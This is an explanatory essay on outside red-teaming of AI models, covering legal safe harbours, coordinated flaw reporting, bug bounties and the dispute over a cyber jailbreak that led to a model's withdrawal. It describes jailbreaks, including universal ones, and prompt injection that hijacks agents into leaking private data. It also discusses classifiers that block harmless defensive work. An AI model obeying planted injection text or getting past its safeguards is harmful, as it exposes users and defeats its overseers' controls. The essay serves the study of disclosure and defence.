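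On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. Authorisation is particularly valuable under the CFAA because liability under the Act depends on whether access was authorised.

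HackerOne's customer guide, *Safe Harbor*, explains that new programmes get the older safe harbour for security research by default but have to opt in to the one for AI. Adopting the AI safe harbour does not widen a programme's scope, so a company can adopt it and still leave its chatbot out of scope. A company cannot retroactively withdraw protection from research that qualified for it. The protection covers only systems that the company owns or controls. The limited exemptions from terms of service may prevent some bans, but the announcement contains no explicit promise to keep accounts open. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but that alone does not mean it has adopted the AI safe harbour.

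### The case for a safe harbour

The argument starts from the claim that outsiders find flaws that insiders miss. Findings in released models support that claim reasonably well. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in models that Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI were already selling, and ordinary users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. Invited testers also find a great deal, as AISI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the claim is strongest for uses and harms that the provider did not think to test.

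Fear deters outsiders from testing models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes an implicit threat that companies will ban people who demonstrate safety flaws.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by FAR.AI, adds that less elite researchers are afraid of breaking the terms of service and losing their accounts, and perhaps of hurting their chances of a job at the companies whose models they test. Nobody can count the studies that people decided not to run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Published jailbreak research is plentiful, which suggests that fear does not stop everyone, but it is probably a strong deterrent for anyone who needs one company's model for years.

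Fear can also keep researchers from reporting flaws they have found. Johnson, policy director at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, writes that many do not report them, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem.

A provider that already invites outsiders to test its models can still avoid choosing those most likely to embarrass it. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers' control of access lets them favour research that matches their own priorities or threatens their business less. Even if the chosen testers are honest, they may never be asked to examine the questions that matter.

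If all of this is right, a researcher's protection should not depend on the provider's goodwill. Much of what advocates have proposed does not go that far. The talk describes a voluntary commitment, and HackerOne's text protects only researchers testing a company that has adopted it, so in both cases the company still decides whether to offer protection. Johnson, however, supports requiring providers to offer safe harbours.

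### Who gets special access

Providers also run programmes that give selected outsiders more than an ordinary account. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited researchers to apply to test its next frontier models before release. They could build new evaluations or make controlled demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Applications closed on 10 January 2025, and OpenAI said the programme did not replace its formal safety testing. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered safety researchers free API credit, but this gave them no extra permission.

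Cybersecurity defenders need some of the same help as attackers, so OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program let outside organisations apply for fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. Project Glasswing is more selective. In June 2026 Anthropic estimated that, for most of the project's partners, a major attack on that partner could affect more than 100 million people.

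These are sensible criteria for protecting software, but they select people by what they defend, not by how well they could examine the model. An academic who studies deception in AI systems, or a charity that works on eating disorders, would not qualify for Glasswing however good their research was. The cyber programmes also leave other restrictions in place, such as those on biology. A few specialist evaluators get much more access. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has said that OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails to test before release. The provider must agree to each such arrangement.

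Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that an independent body run researcher access instead. European law offers a partial model. The Digital Services Act lets researchers studying risks to society request data from very large online platforms, and AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics have used it to ask Microsoft how the public uses its Copilot assistant. But this right covers only data about a service and does not include permission to attack the model.

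### The European code

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market. This includes access to the models' chains of thought and to the versions with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. Signatories must publish their criteria for judging applications and may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. The commitment does not apply to a model that qualifies under the Code as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

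The same passage rules out "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. It therefore covers both lawsuits and bans. Evaluators keep this protection as long as they meet the following conditions:

- They do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission.
- They do not deliberately access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law.
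- They do not deliberately use their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety.
- They do not use their findings to threaten the provider or its users.
- They follow the provider's published disclosure procedure, which normally cannot hold up publication for more than 30 business days.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The protection seems to cover only evaluators whom a signatory has admitted. Published criteria make it harder for a provider to turn away a qualified critic without explanation, but the provider still decides who meets them. A hobbyist like Pliny, working from an ordinary account, gets no clear protection.

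### Attackers who claim to be researchers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard rules of engagement for researchers, along with standard flaw reports and legal safe harbours. Rules of this kind, like the European conditions above, make protection depend on what people did rather than what they call themselves. This addresses the obvious objection to a safe harbour, that a criminal caught jailbreaking a model will claim to have been doing research. Someone who sold a jailbreak, used it to break into a hospital or demanded money to keep it secret would not qualify for protection. HackerOne's guide likewise excludes research done for extortion.

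This answer works well for legal protection, because a company or court decides whether it applies afterwards, when there is evidence of what the person did with the result. An attacker therefore gains little by falsely claiming to do research. A promise not to sue also doesn't require the provider to switch off any classifiers.

A safe harbour works less well for technical protection, which keeps researchers' accounts open. During a test, a researcher and an attacker may send exactly the same text, so a provider that leaves both accounts open may be helping the attacker to practise. The provider could vet researchers beforehand, perhaps with universities vouching for them, or it could ban accounts first and offer researchers fast-track appeals, which Harrington and Vermeulen recommend. Vetting shuts out people without credentials, and appeals interrupt the work, so some legitimate research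 on the most dangerous subjects will probably be lost.

It also remains unclear whether some honest research is allowed. To show that a jailbreak gives real help with a weapon, a tester may have to obtain the dangerous instructions, and it is unclear how much a tester may collect before the collection itself endangers the public. An AI agent under test may act on a website whose owner never agreed to the test. No provider can authorise a tester to create illegal material, such as sexual images of children.

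HackerOne advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. If the researcher and the company later disagree about good faith, its guide refers both to the accepted best practices of security research rather than letting the company decide alone. Those practices are still forming in AI, a new field that Stanford HAI describes as having no settled norms for reporting flaws or for outside research. Two reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether the same safe harbour protects someone who found a particular jailbreak.

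## How flaws are reported and made public

A researcher who finds a flaw in a public model has to decide whom to tell, how much to say, and when. A flaw is any reproducible behaviour of an AI system that creates a risk of harm, including wrong medical advice as well as security holes. People who find faults in ordinary software face the same decisions, and most proposals for reporting AI flaws start from the practices they have developed over some 30 years.

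### Coordinated disclosure in software

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines coordinated disclosure as a practice in which the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor first, and tells the public only after the vendor has had enough time to deal with it. US civilian government agencies must have a policy for handling reports of flaws.

Suppose a researcher discovers that an online shop lets anyone reset another customer's password. She reports it to the shop privately and includes the steps to reproduce the fault. The shop confirms the fault and agrees to a publication date. An engineer finds where the code is missing a check, adds it, and repeats the researcher's steps to make sure they now fail. The researcher then publishes her finding and gets the credit. If the shop has done nothing by the agreed date, she can publish anyway, which gives the shop a reason to fix the fault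 promptly.

AI companies handle security flaws in their own software in much the same way. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, asks the reporter to keep the flaw confidential while it works on a fix, and then agrees a timetable for publication. It credits reporters by name or alias if they wish. The policy sets no deadline after which a reporter may publish an unfixed flaw. OpenAI says it will generally not enter flaws on its own servers in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so many repaired flaws in a service like ChatGPT will probably never appear there. The policy does not cover jailbreaks or other unwanted model behaviour, which OpenAI directs people to report through separate channels.

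### Where AI models differ

A language model's behaviour is spread across its weights, so nobody can find a single line of code that makes it answer a dangerous question. The provider can retrain the model, rewrite the system prompt or add a classifier, but none of these is certain to remove the cause. Even if the researcher's original prompt stops working, a reworded version may still work.

A fix can also block harmless requests. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, which block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe. The company made this margin larger than for earlier models, knowing it would block some programmers doing ordinary defensive work. A software patch that locked out some honest customers would count as a new bug, but with a classifier the provider chooses how many harmless requests to block in order to stop more attacks.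 Someone who reports a flaw may reasonably think the provider chose badly.

Many AI flaws are matters of degree, unlike the password fault, which either works or does not. A jailbreak may succeed on a third of attempts and for only some kinds of request, and its answers may help a beginner but not an expert. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks therefore runs from 0 to 4. People may also disagree about whether a flaw exists. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Under that definition, reporters have little basis for showing that a behaviour is a flaw if the provider hasn't said much about what the model is for.

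A flaw in one company's model often turns up in another's. Software products that use the same library can also share a flaw, but the library's maintainer can fix it for all of them. Competing AI models have no such common part, so each provider has to make its own fix. A researcher who tells only one provider, and publishes once that provider has fixed the flaw, will expose users of the other affected models.

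### A standard report and somewhere to send it

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposes adapting coordinated disclosure to these conditions. Besides the safe harbours discussed earlier, it recommends a standard flaw report, broader disclosure programmes at the companies, and a centre that passes each report to everyone the flaw affects. Longpre and Appel explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that researchers often do not know what to report, when, or to whom.

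A fictional case shows how the report would work. A nurse in Texas notices that a chatbot, Model A, sometimes recommends far too much fever medicine for children when parents ask in Spanish. The model treats a weight in pounds as kilograms, so for a child who weighs 44 pounds (20 kilograms), it calculates a dose for 44 kilograms, which is more than double the right amount. The nurse asks 200 such questions, each in a new conversation, and gets the error 14 times. She then fills in the report.

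| Field | What the nurse enters |
|---|---|
| System | Model A, the March version, in the free phone app, used in Texas |
| Time | 4 to 6 May, with the time of each wrong answer |
| Description | The model reads pounds as kilograms and more than doubles the dose |
| How to reproduce it | The 200 questions, the app's settings, and a note to start a new conversation each time |
| Policy violated | The provider's published promise of safe health information |
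| Frequency | 14 wrong doses in 200 answers, or 7% |
| Tags for sorting | Health, children, Spanish, may affect other models |

The frequency field matters most for a flaw that appears only some of the time. From 14 errors in 200 trials, the provider can infer that the true rate for such questions is probably between 4% and 11%. If its engineers try the question five times and see no error, they will know this proves very little. In the policy field, the nurse must state which rule the model broke, so the provider cannot simply reply that the model worked as intended.

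She also asks two rival models the same questions. Model B makes the mistake 9 times and Model C never does. By a rule of thumb for tests with no failures, Model C's true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, so she should report the problem to its provider too.

Today the nurse would have to find and fill in a separate form for each company. Under the proposal, she sends one report to the coordination centre, which forwards it to all three providers and to a firm that has built Model A into a parenting app. The centre also sets a publication date 60 days ahead.

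Model A's provider adds a check, and the errors fall to 1 in 200. But the model now refuses 10 of 200 questions that give the weight in kilograms, which it would have answered correctly without the check. The nurse and the provider may disagree about whether the flaw is fixed. Model B's provider asks for another month. The centre has to weigh that request against the risk that children will get a wrong dose in the meantime. It would do better to warn parents at once, since they can protect their children by reading the packet. If a child had already been harmed, the case would also be an incident, which some laws require companies to report to governments.

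### What exists so far

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source form for reporting flaws, developed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several coordinating bodies. The form has six required fields. After the reporter answers a few questions about the kind of flaw, it shows only the further questions that apply. The reporter can send the completed report to several developers, coordinators and public registries at once, or download it and send it privately.

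The researchers also compared 12 existing reporting systems. OpenAI's form for security flaws was the shortest, with 7 fields, and the research organisation MITRE's form was the longest, with 53. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Most asked for little more than a model's name, although developers said they also needed the version, the product and the user's location. Many of the AI researchers consulted for the study did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

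Only one of the 12 systems included guidance on sexual images of children. Possessing such images can be a crime whatever the purpose, so someone who attaches one to a report as evidence that a model produces them could be breaking the law.

A shared form saves the reporter work but does not oblige anyone to fix the flaw. A centre that stored working jailbreaks for every leading model would also attract thieves, and each extra recipient increases the chance of a leak. The nurse's dosage questions can safely go to dozens of organisations, but a method for getting weapons instructions should go only to those that can do something about it, perhaps with the full details held back until a recipient asks for them.

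### What the bounty programmes pay for

Several providers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope.

| Programme | What it covers | Highest reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Security holes in OpenAI's software | About $172,000 with bonuses | Silence until a fix, then agreed publication |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | No terms in the announcement |
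| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biology | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biology | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement, even after a fix |
| Anthropic programme for Fable 5 | Cybersecurity jailbreaks | None named in the announcement | No terms in the announcement |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Harmful actions by AI products, data theft and similar faults | $30,000 with bonuses | Allows public disclosure |

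OpenAI (2026) started its Safety Bug Bounty in March to cover harms that are not security holes in the usual sense. It pays for reports that show, for example, how text planted by an attacker can take control of someone's AI agent and make it leak private information. The hijacking must work at least half the time. This rule screens out flukes but also excludes serious flaws, because a planted web page that hijacked 40% of agents would hijack 4,000 of the first 10,000 to read it. The rule is also hard to apply to borderline cases. A flaw that works half the time has about a 41% chance of succeeding fewer than ten times in 20 trials, so a reporter needs many more trials to show that it qualifies.

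The programme excludes general jailbreaks. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. The flaw the nurse reported would meet the first condition but might fail the second, because a model that confuses pounds with kilograms has no single line of code to correct. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, reports that the top reward is $7,500.

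OpenAI handles biology separately. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first tester whose single prompt got the model to answer five forbidden questions. OpenAI vetted applicants, who also signed a non-disclosure agreement. In July OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) runs through HackerOne and also concentrates on biology. Accepted testers get free access to a copy of the latest model with its current classifiers, so they avoid the cost that limits many outside researchers. The top reward for a universal jailbreak rose from $15,000 in an earlier round to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and is now $35,000. The company added the programme for Fable 5's cyber safeguards when it put the model back on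 sale in July.

Google's scheme resembles a traditional security bounty. It pays up to $20,000, before bonuses, for "rogue actions" in a flagship product and $15,000 for the theft of sensitive data, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. Longpre and colleagues note that Google sends reports of forbidden content to other channels.

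The largest recent increase in rewards was for conventional security flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI more than quadrupled the midpoints of its rewards for medium to critical security holes. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives the company's own example: the reward for a one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account rises from $6,500 to $51,577. OpenAI would pay slightly less for a universal jailbreak that gets biological weapons information out of its best model. Rewards are a poor guide to how seriously a company takes each danger, because they also reflect what skilled people can earn elsewhere. But they do influence where outsiders spend their time, and nobody offers a comparable sum for finding that a model gives the wrong medicine dose for a child.

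Open programmes can be overwhelmed by unreliable reports. Clubic reports that curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of them, many written with AI. A programme that paid for any bad answer from a chatbot could expect far more. Vetting reduces the number of unreliable reports, and so does paying for proof. OpenAI, for example, pays a 15% bonus for reports that demonstrate the fault reproducibly.

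### What secrecy costs

The non-disclosure agreements cover nearly everything a tester learns. OpenAI's biology programme applies them to prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic lets participants say that its programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed, or to describe the classifiers, test questions or models. Anthropic may indefinitely use and publish whatever they submit.

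There are good reasons to keep the prompts and questions secret. A prompt that extracts instructions for a biological weapon could help someone build one, and future testers could prepare for questions they had already seen. But neither reason justifies withholding how many people tried, how many hours they spent, or how many succeeded. When OpenAI raised its reward to $50,000, it did not say whether anyone had won the earlier $25,000. Readers therefore cannot tell whether nobody won it or several people won it in an afternoon, which would give opposite impressions of the safeguards. Anthropic published such figures for its open challenge in 2025 without giving attackers any usable help.

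Secrecy also prevents testers from warning other companies. Someone in Anthropic's programme who finds a universal jailbreak may suspect that it also works on Google's and OpenAI's models, but the agreement requires Anthropic's express consent before that person can tell those companies. Companies could solve this by giving testers standing permission to report such flaws in confidence to other affected providers.

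Because the best-equipped testers say almost nothing, the public record consists largely of weakly documented alarms and companies' descriptions of their own safeguards.

### Whether to publish a jailbreak

Publishing a flaw lets users protect themselves. A hospital can switch off its chatbot if it learns that the chatbot can leak patient records. Publication also lets others check the claim, and it embarrasses a provider that has been slow to act. But it also shows attackers how to exploit the flaw.

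Anthropic observes that security specialists have long held that publishing software flaws responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. The argument holds for software because thousands of system administrators can read the notice and install the patch. But only the provider can fix a jailbreak of a hosted model. Other providers and safety researchers can learn from the method, but a hospital administrator has no use for it. Attackers can try it immediately, and if the fix is partial, they can develop variations of it.

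One advantage of hosting a model is that the provider can change its safeguards for everyone at once. A software company has to wait for customers to install a patch, and attackers use that delay. An old jailbreak that the provider has actually fixed is therefore safer to publish than an old software flaw. With open weights, the provider cannot fix a jailbreak in copies people already have, but attackers can remove the safeguards from those copies anyway, so publishing one more jailbreak makes less difference.

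The best compromise is usually to publish the result without the method, as FAR.AI did with its test of four models. Users got a warning, and two providers had to answer publicly for poor results. Vetted researchers could repeat the test, but ordinary readers could not, which is a loss. There is little reason to withhold details of a flaw like the nurse's, because a person could give a child too much medicine without a published method.

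A provider may prefer silence for reasons other than safety. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak scores 0 for how easily attackers can obtain it if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score if it is public. This is a fair way to measure immediate danger, but it also means that keeping a flaw confidential can lower its rating before the provider has fixed it.

### Pliny's two choices

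According to *Time* magazine, as retold in Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026), the hacker known as Pliny the Liberator began sharing his techniques publicly after several companies ignored his private warnings. He has since worked with OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. If this account is right, publishing got him the attention that his private warnings had not. He also runs an online community of more than 20,000 people who develop jailbreaks together, and a method shared with that many people will reach some who want to misuse it.

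His public claim about Fable 5 in June 2026 led Anthropic to respond publicly, which a private email might not have done. But outsiders still had to decide whether to believe him or the company.

In July he made the opposite choice, saying he had a jailbreak that worked on all the leading models but was withholding it, partly for fear of "more model bans". Weeks earlier, the US government had restricted Fable 5 over a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic then suspended the model for all users until 1 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*.

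If the claim is true, withholding the method kept criminals from getting a tool for attacking every major model when no provider had a fix ready. But attackers still learned from the announcement that such a method might exist, while users got no success rate or model answers to help them judge their risk. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that month, but its search covered only a tiny share of possible attacks, so the result does not refute his claim. His record of breaking earlier models is not proof that this method works. The claim deserves attention but little confidence until someone whom both he and the companies trust has tested the method.

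Whether the providers knew the method matters more than whether the public did. If he kept it from them too, all of their models remained open to anyone who found it independently. A confidential report to every affected company would have let them fix the flaw without revealing the method to anyone else, and the proposed coordination centre should handle flaws like this. However, Longpre and Appel list government agencies among the centre's recipients, which would hardly reassure a researcher who stays silent because he fears a government ban. The centre would need clear rules on when it tells a government about a flaw and what the providers may do first, or the people with the most alarming findings may avoid it.

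His stated fear also complicates the idea that publishing flaws pushes companies to act. That pressure is useful when it leads to a better safeguard. But if a report may instead cause millions of people to lose a product they rely on, a researcher who likes the product has a reason to stay silent.

### What a provider owes a reporter

Someone who reports a flaw has usually done the provider a service, often without pay. At the least, the provider should offer a reporting channel that people can find, confirm receipt of the report, try to reproduce the flaw, and tell the reporter the outcome. If it rejects the report, it should give a reason specific enough for the reporter to answer. Longpre and Appel also want reporters to be able to stay anonymous and remain in contact while the provider works on a fix. Many companies offer only an email address, which does not support this well.

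OpenAI already promises most of these things to people who find security flaws in its software. It could extend them to people who find dangerous model behaviour, but not to every user who complains of a wrong answer, because there would be too many complaints to handle. A report that states the model version, the steps to reproduce the behaviour and the failure rate deserves a proper investigation, and the standard form would help staff identify such reports.

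Testers should be able to predict whether a report will earn a reward. Anthropic decides what counts as a substantial jailbreak by its "sole criteria and discretion", so a tester whose report is rejected after weeks of work has little basis for an appeal. OpenAI set a better example in one respect when it raised its security rewards in November and offered to pay the difference to people whose reports it had rewarded in the previous 30 days.

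A provider should also tell the reporter when they can publish. The European code normally lets the evaluators it protects publish after no more than 30 business days, and companies could offer all reporters a similar limit. Companies could ask for longer if publishing the method would endanger people and no adequate fix exists. Even then, the reporter should be free to say that the flaw exists, which model version has it, and how long the company has known about it.

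## When a reported flaw justifies withdrawing a public model

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public, Anthropic withdrew it from every customer. Researchers at Amazon had reported a jailbreak, and the US government had responded with an export control order, the first it had used to restrict an AI model. Anthropic and the government agreed that someone had bypassed a safeguard but disagreed about whether that justified withdrawing the model.

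### From the report to the suspension

In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says the company told the government several times about the planned release of Fable 5 and officials did not object. But the administration had already fallen out with Anthropic over military use of its models, and officials suspected that a South Korean telecoms company with access to Mythos had ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a newspaper report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

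IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* points out that Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud host, but also its competitor. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models.

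That version comes from two people familiar with Amazon. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* repeats a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon says only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

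On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company got a 90-minute deadline and no earlier warning of a national security threat, but officials said they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade it to act voluntarily. Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get government approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

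The order was poorly suited to the flaw, because an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and Mythos 5's approved users already had the abilities that the jailbreak supposedly unlocked. The separate worry about foreign access to Mythos may explain why the order covered that model too.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks reached an impasse by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

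### What each side said about the flaw

The administration made its public case mainly through David Sacks, an adviser to the president. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. He said Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly". In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says Anthropic first claimed the problem was not real. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the problem.

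Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the same method, according to a Semafor report that Financial Express summarises. If so, this was a stronger reason to act quickly than anything known about Amazon's tests. The report did not include the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company.

Anthropic argued that the flaw was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and the vulnerabilities in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed were minor and already known. After two more weeks of review, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code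 showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The main outside support comes from Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Turning the model's output into test scripts took several manual steps. She considers this everyday defensive work, not a bypass. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls, but by her account they had not read the paper, so the letter shows how much they value the model but is weak evidence about the flaw.

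| Claim | Who makes it | What others add |
|---|---|---|
| Testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch | Anthropic | CyberScoop gives 1,000 hours, also from Anthropic |
| No tester had found a universal jailbreak | Anthropic | FAR.AI found none in July, in a limited search |
| Weaker models find the same vulnerabilities | Anthropic | Moussouris agrees that the work was routine, but nobody else has published a comparison |
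| The new classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | A government centre tested the safeguards but published no figures |
| Anthropic refused to act | Sacks and unnamed sources | A source close to Anthropic denies it |
| A group linked to China used the method | Unnamed sources | Anthropic disputes it |

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy, notes that the UK AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours. Within days it had extended the method to longer agentic work. Anthropic disclosed this itself and evidently did not consider the jailbreak universal.

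Anthropic's comparison shows that the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker little help, but the same method might have produced much more on harder code. Anthropic says the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but does not describe testing it on vulnerabilities that only Mythos can find. Such a test would have addressed the government's concern far better than showing that Haiku could repeat an easy example.

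### The safety margin

Anthropic's claim that a bypass can be harmless depends on how it sets its classifiers. It sorts cyber requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are normal work for an authorised tester and a crime for anyone else.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, mostly help defenders.
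- Benign uses include debugging and installing patches.

Anthropic wants to block all prohibited and high-risk requests to Fable 5. As a safety margin, it also blocks some low-risk and benign requests. In its view, Amazon's researchers bypassed the blocks on requests within this margin, but not those on prohibited or high-risk requests.

A wider margin makes reports like Amazon's more likely, because the classifiers block more harmless requests that a tester can "unlock". If every bypass counted equally, a provider could improve its record by narrowing the margin, which would reduce reports of jailbreaks but let more dangerous requests through.

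Anthropic responded to the dispute with a new classifier that blocks a behaviour the company itself calls routine defensive work. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris objects to "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while the bugs remain. Anthropic has not said how many more harmless requests it now blocks, so outsiders cannot weigh that increase against the 99% figure. That figure also covers only the method in Amazon's report, so it does not measure how well the classifier would block a new method.

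A provider can reduce the burden of its safeguards on legitimate users by checking who is asking. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers of access that Anthropic introduced in October. The company ran Claude Opus 5.5 through ten simulated cyber operations, five times each. With the public safeguards on, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. In the tier for defensive work, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. In the tier for authorised attack testers, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The results show how much a provider can relax its safeguards for vetted users while keeping them strict for everyone else, but they do not measure how often ordinary programmers are blocked, because the tasks imitate attacks.

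### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates jailbreaks on four axes. Anthropic was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | No gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
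| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the method into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the method | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

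The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Assessors may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous in itself, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak could do more harm when combined with another unfixed flaw.

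Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that was disclosed in December 2021. If a jailbreak that month had got a model to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Even if the jailbreak worked on nothing else and so scored zero for breadth, an assessor could have raised the final level because the vulnerability was new, critical and present in so much software. A jailbreak that produced the same output today would get CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero.

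By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak in the Amazon report also gave no capability gain, so it too would get CJS-0. It suits Anthropic very well that the scale rates the incident behind it as merely informational. The scale may still be right, because a jailbreak that yields only what anyone can already get is a poor reason for withdrawing a model. But the Log4Shell example, like Anthropic's defence, leaves out what the same method might release when used on other flaws. Careful researchers test on known flaws because this is safer than hunting for new ones. If assessors look only at the outputs in the report, these researchers will keep scoring zero, even for methods that would release much more. Assessors should run the method on unpublished flaws of increasing difficulty and score the best result.

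### Where the scale is weakest

Whether a reported flaw justifies withdrawing a public model depends on the baseline, the set of tools an attacker is assumed to have already. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, called the choice of baseline an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

Anthropic's draft measures gain against "comparable publicly deployed resources", a phrase that is open to interpretation. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of about $58. If everything a jailbroken Grok 4.5 will do counts as widely available, one provider's weak safeguards make every other provider's flaws look less severe. Two providers could each cite the other's flaws to excuse their own. A stricter baseline would include only what hosted models provide without a jailbreak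 and what open models can do with their safeguards removed. Anthropic's defence partly meets this standard, because Anthropic said other public models could find the vulnerabilities in the demonstration without a bypass.

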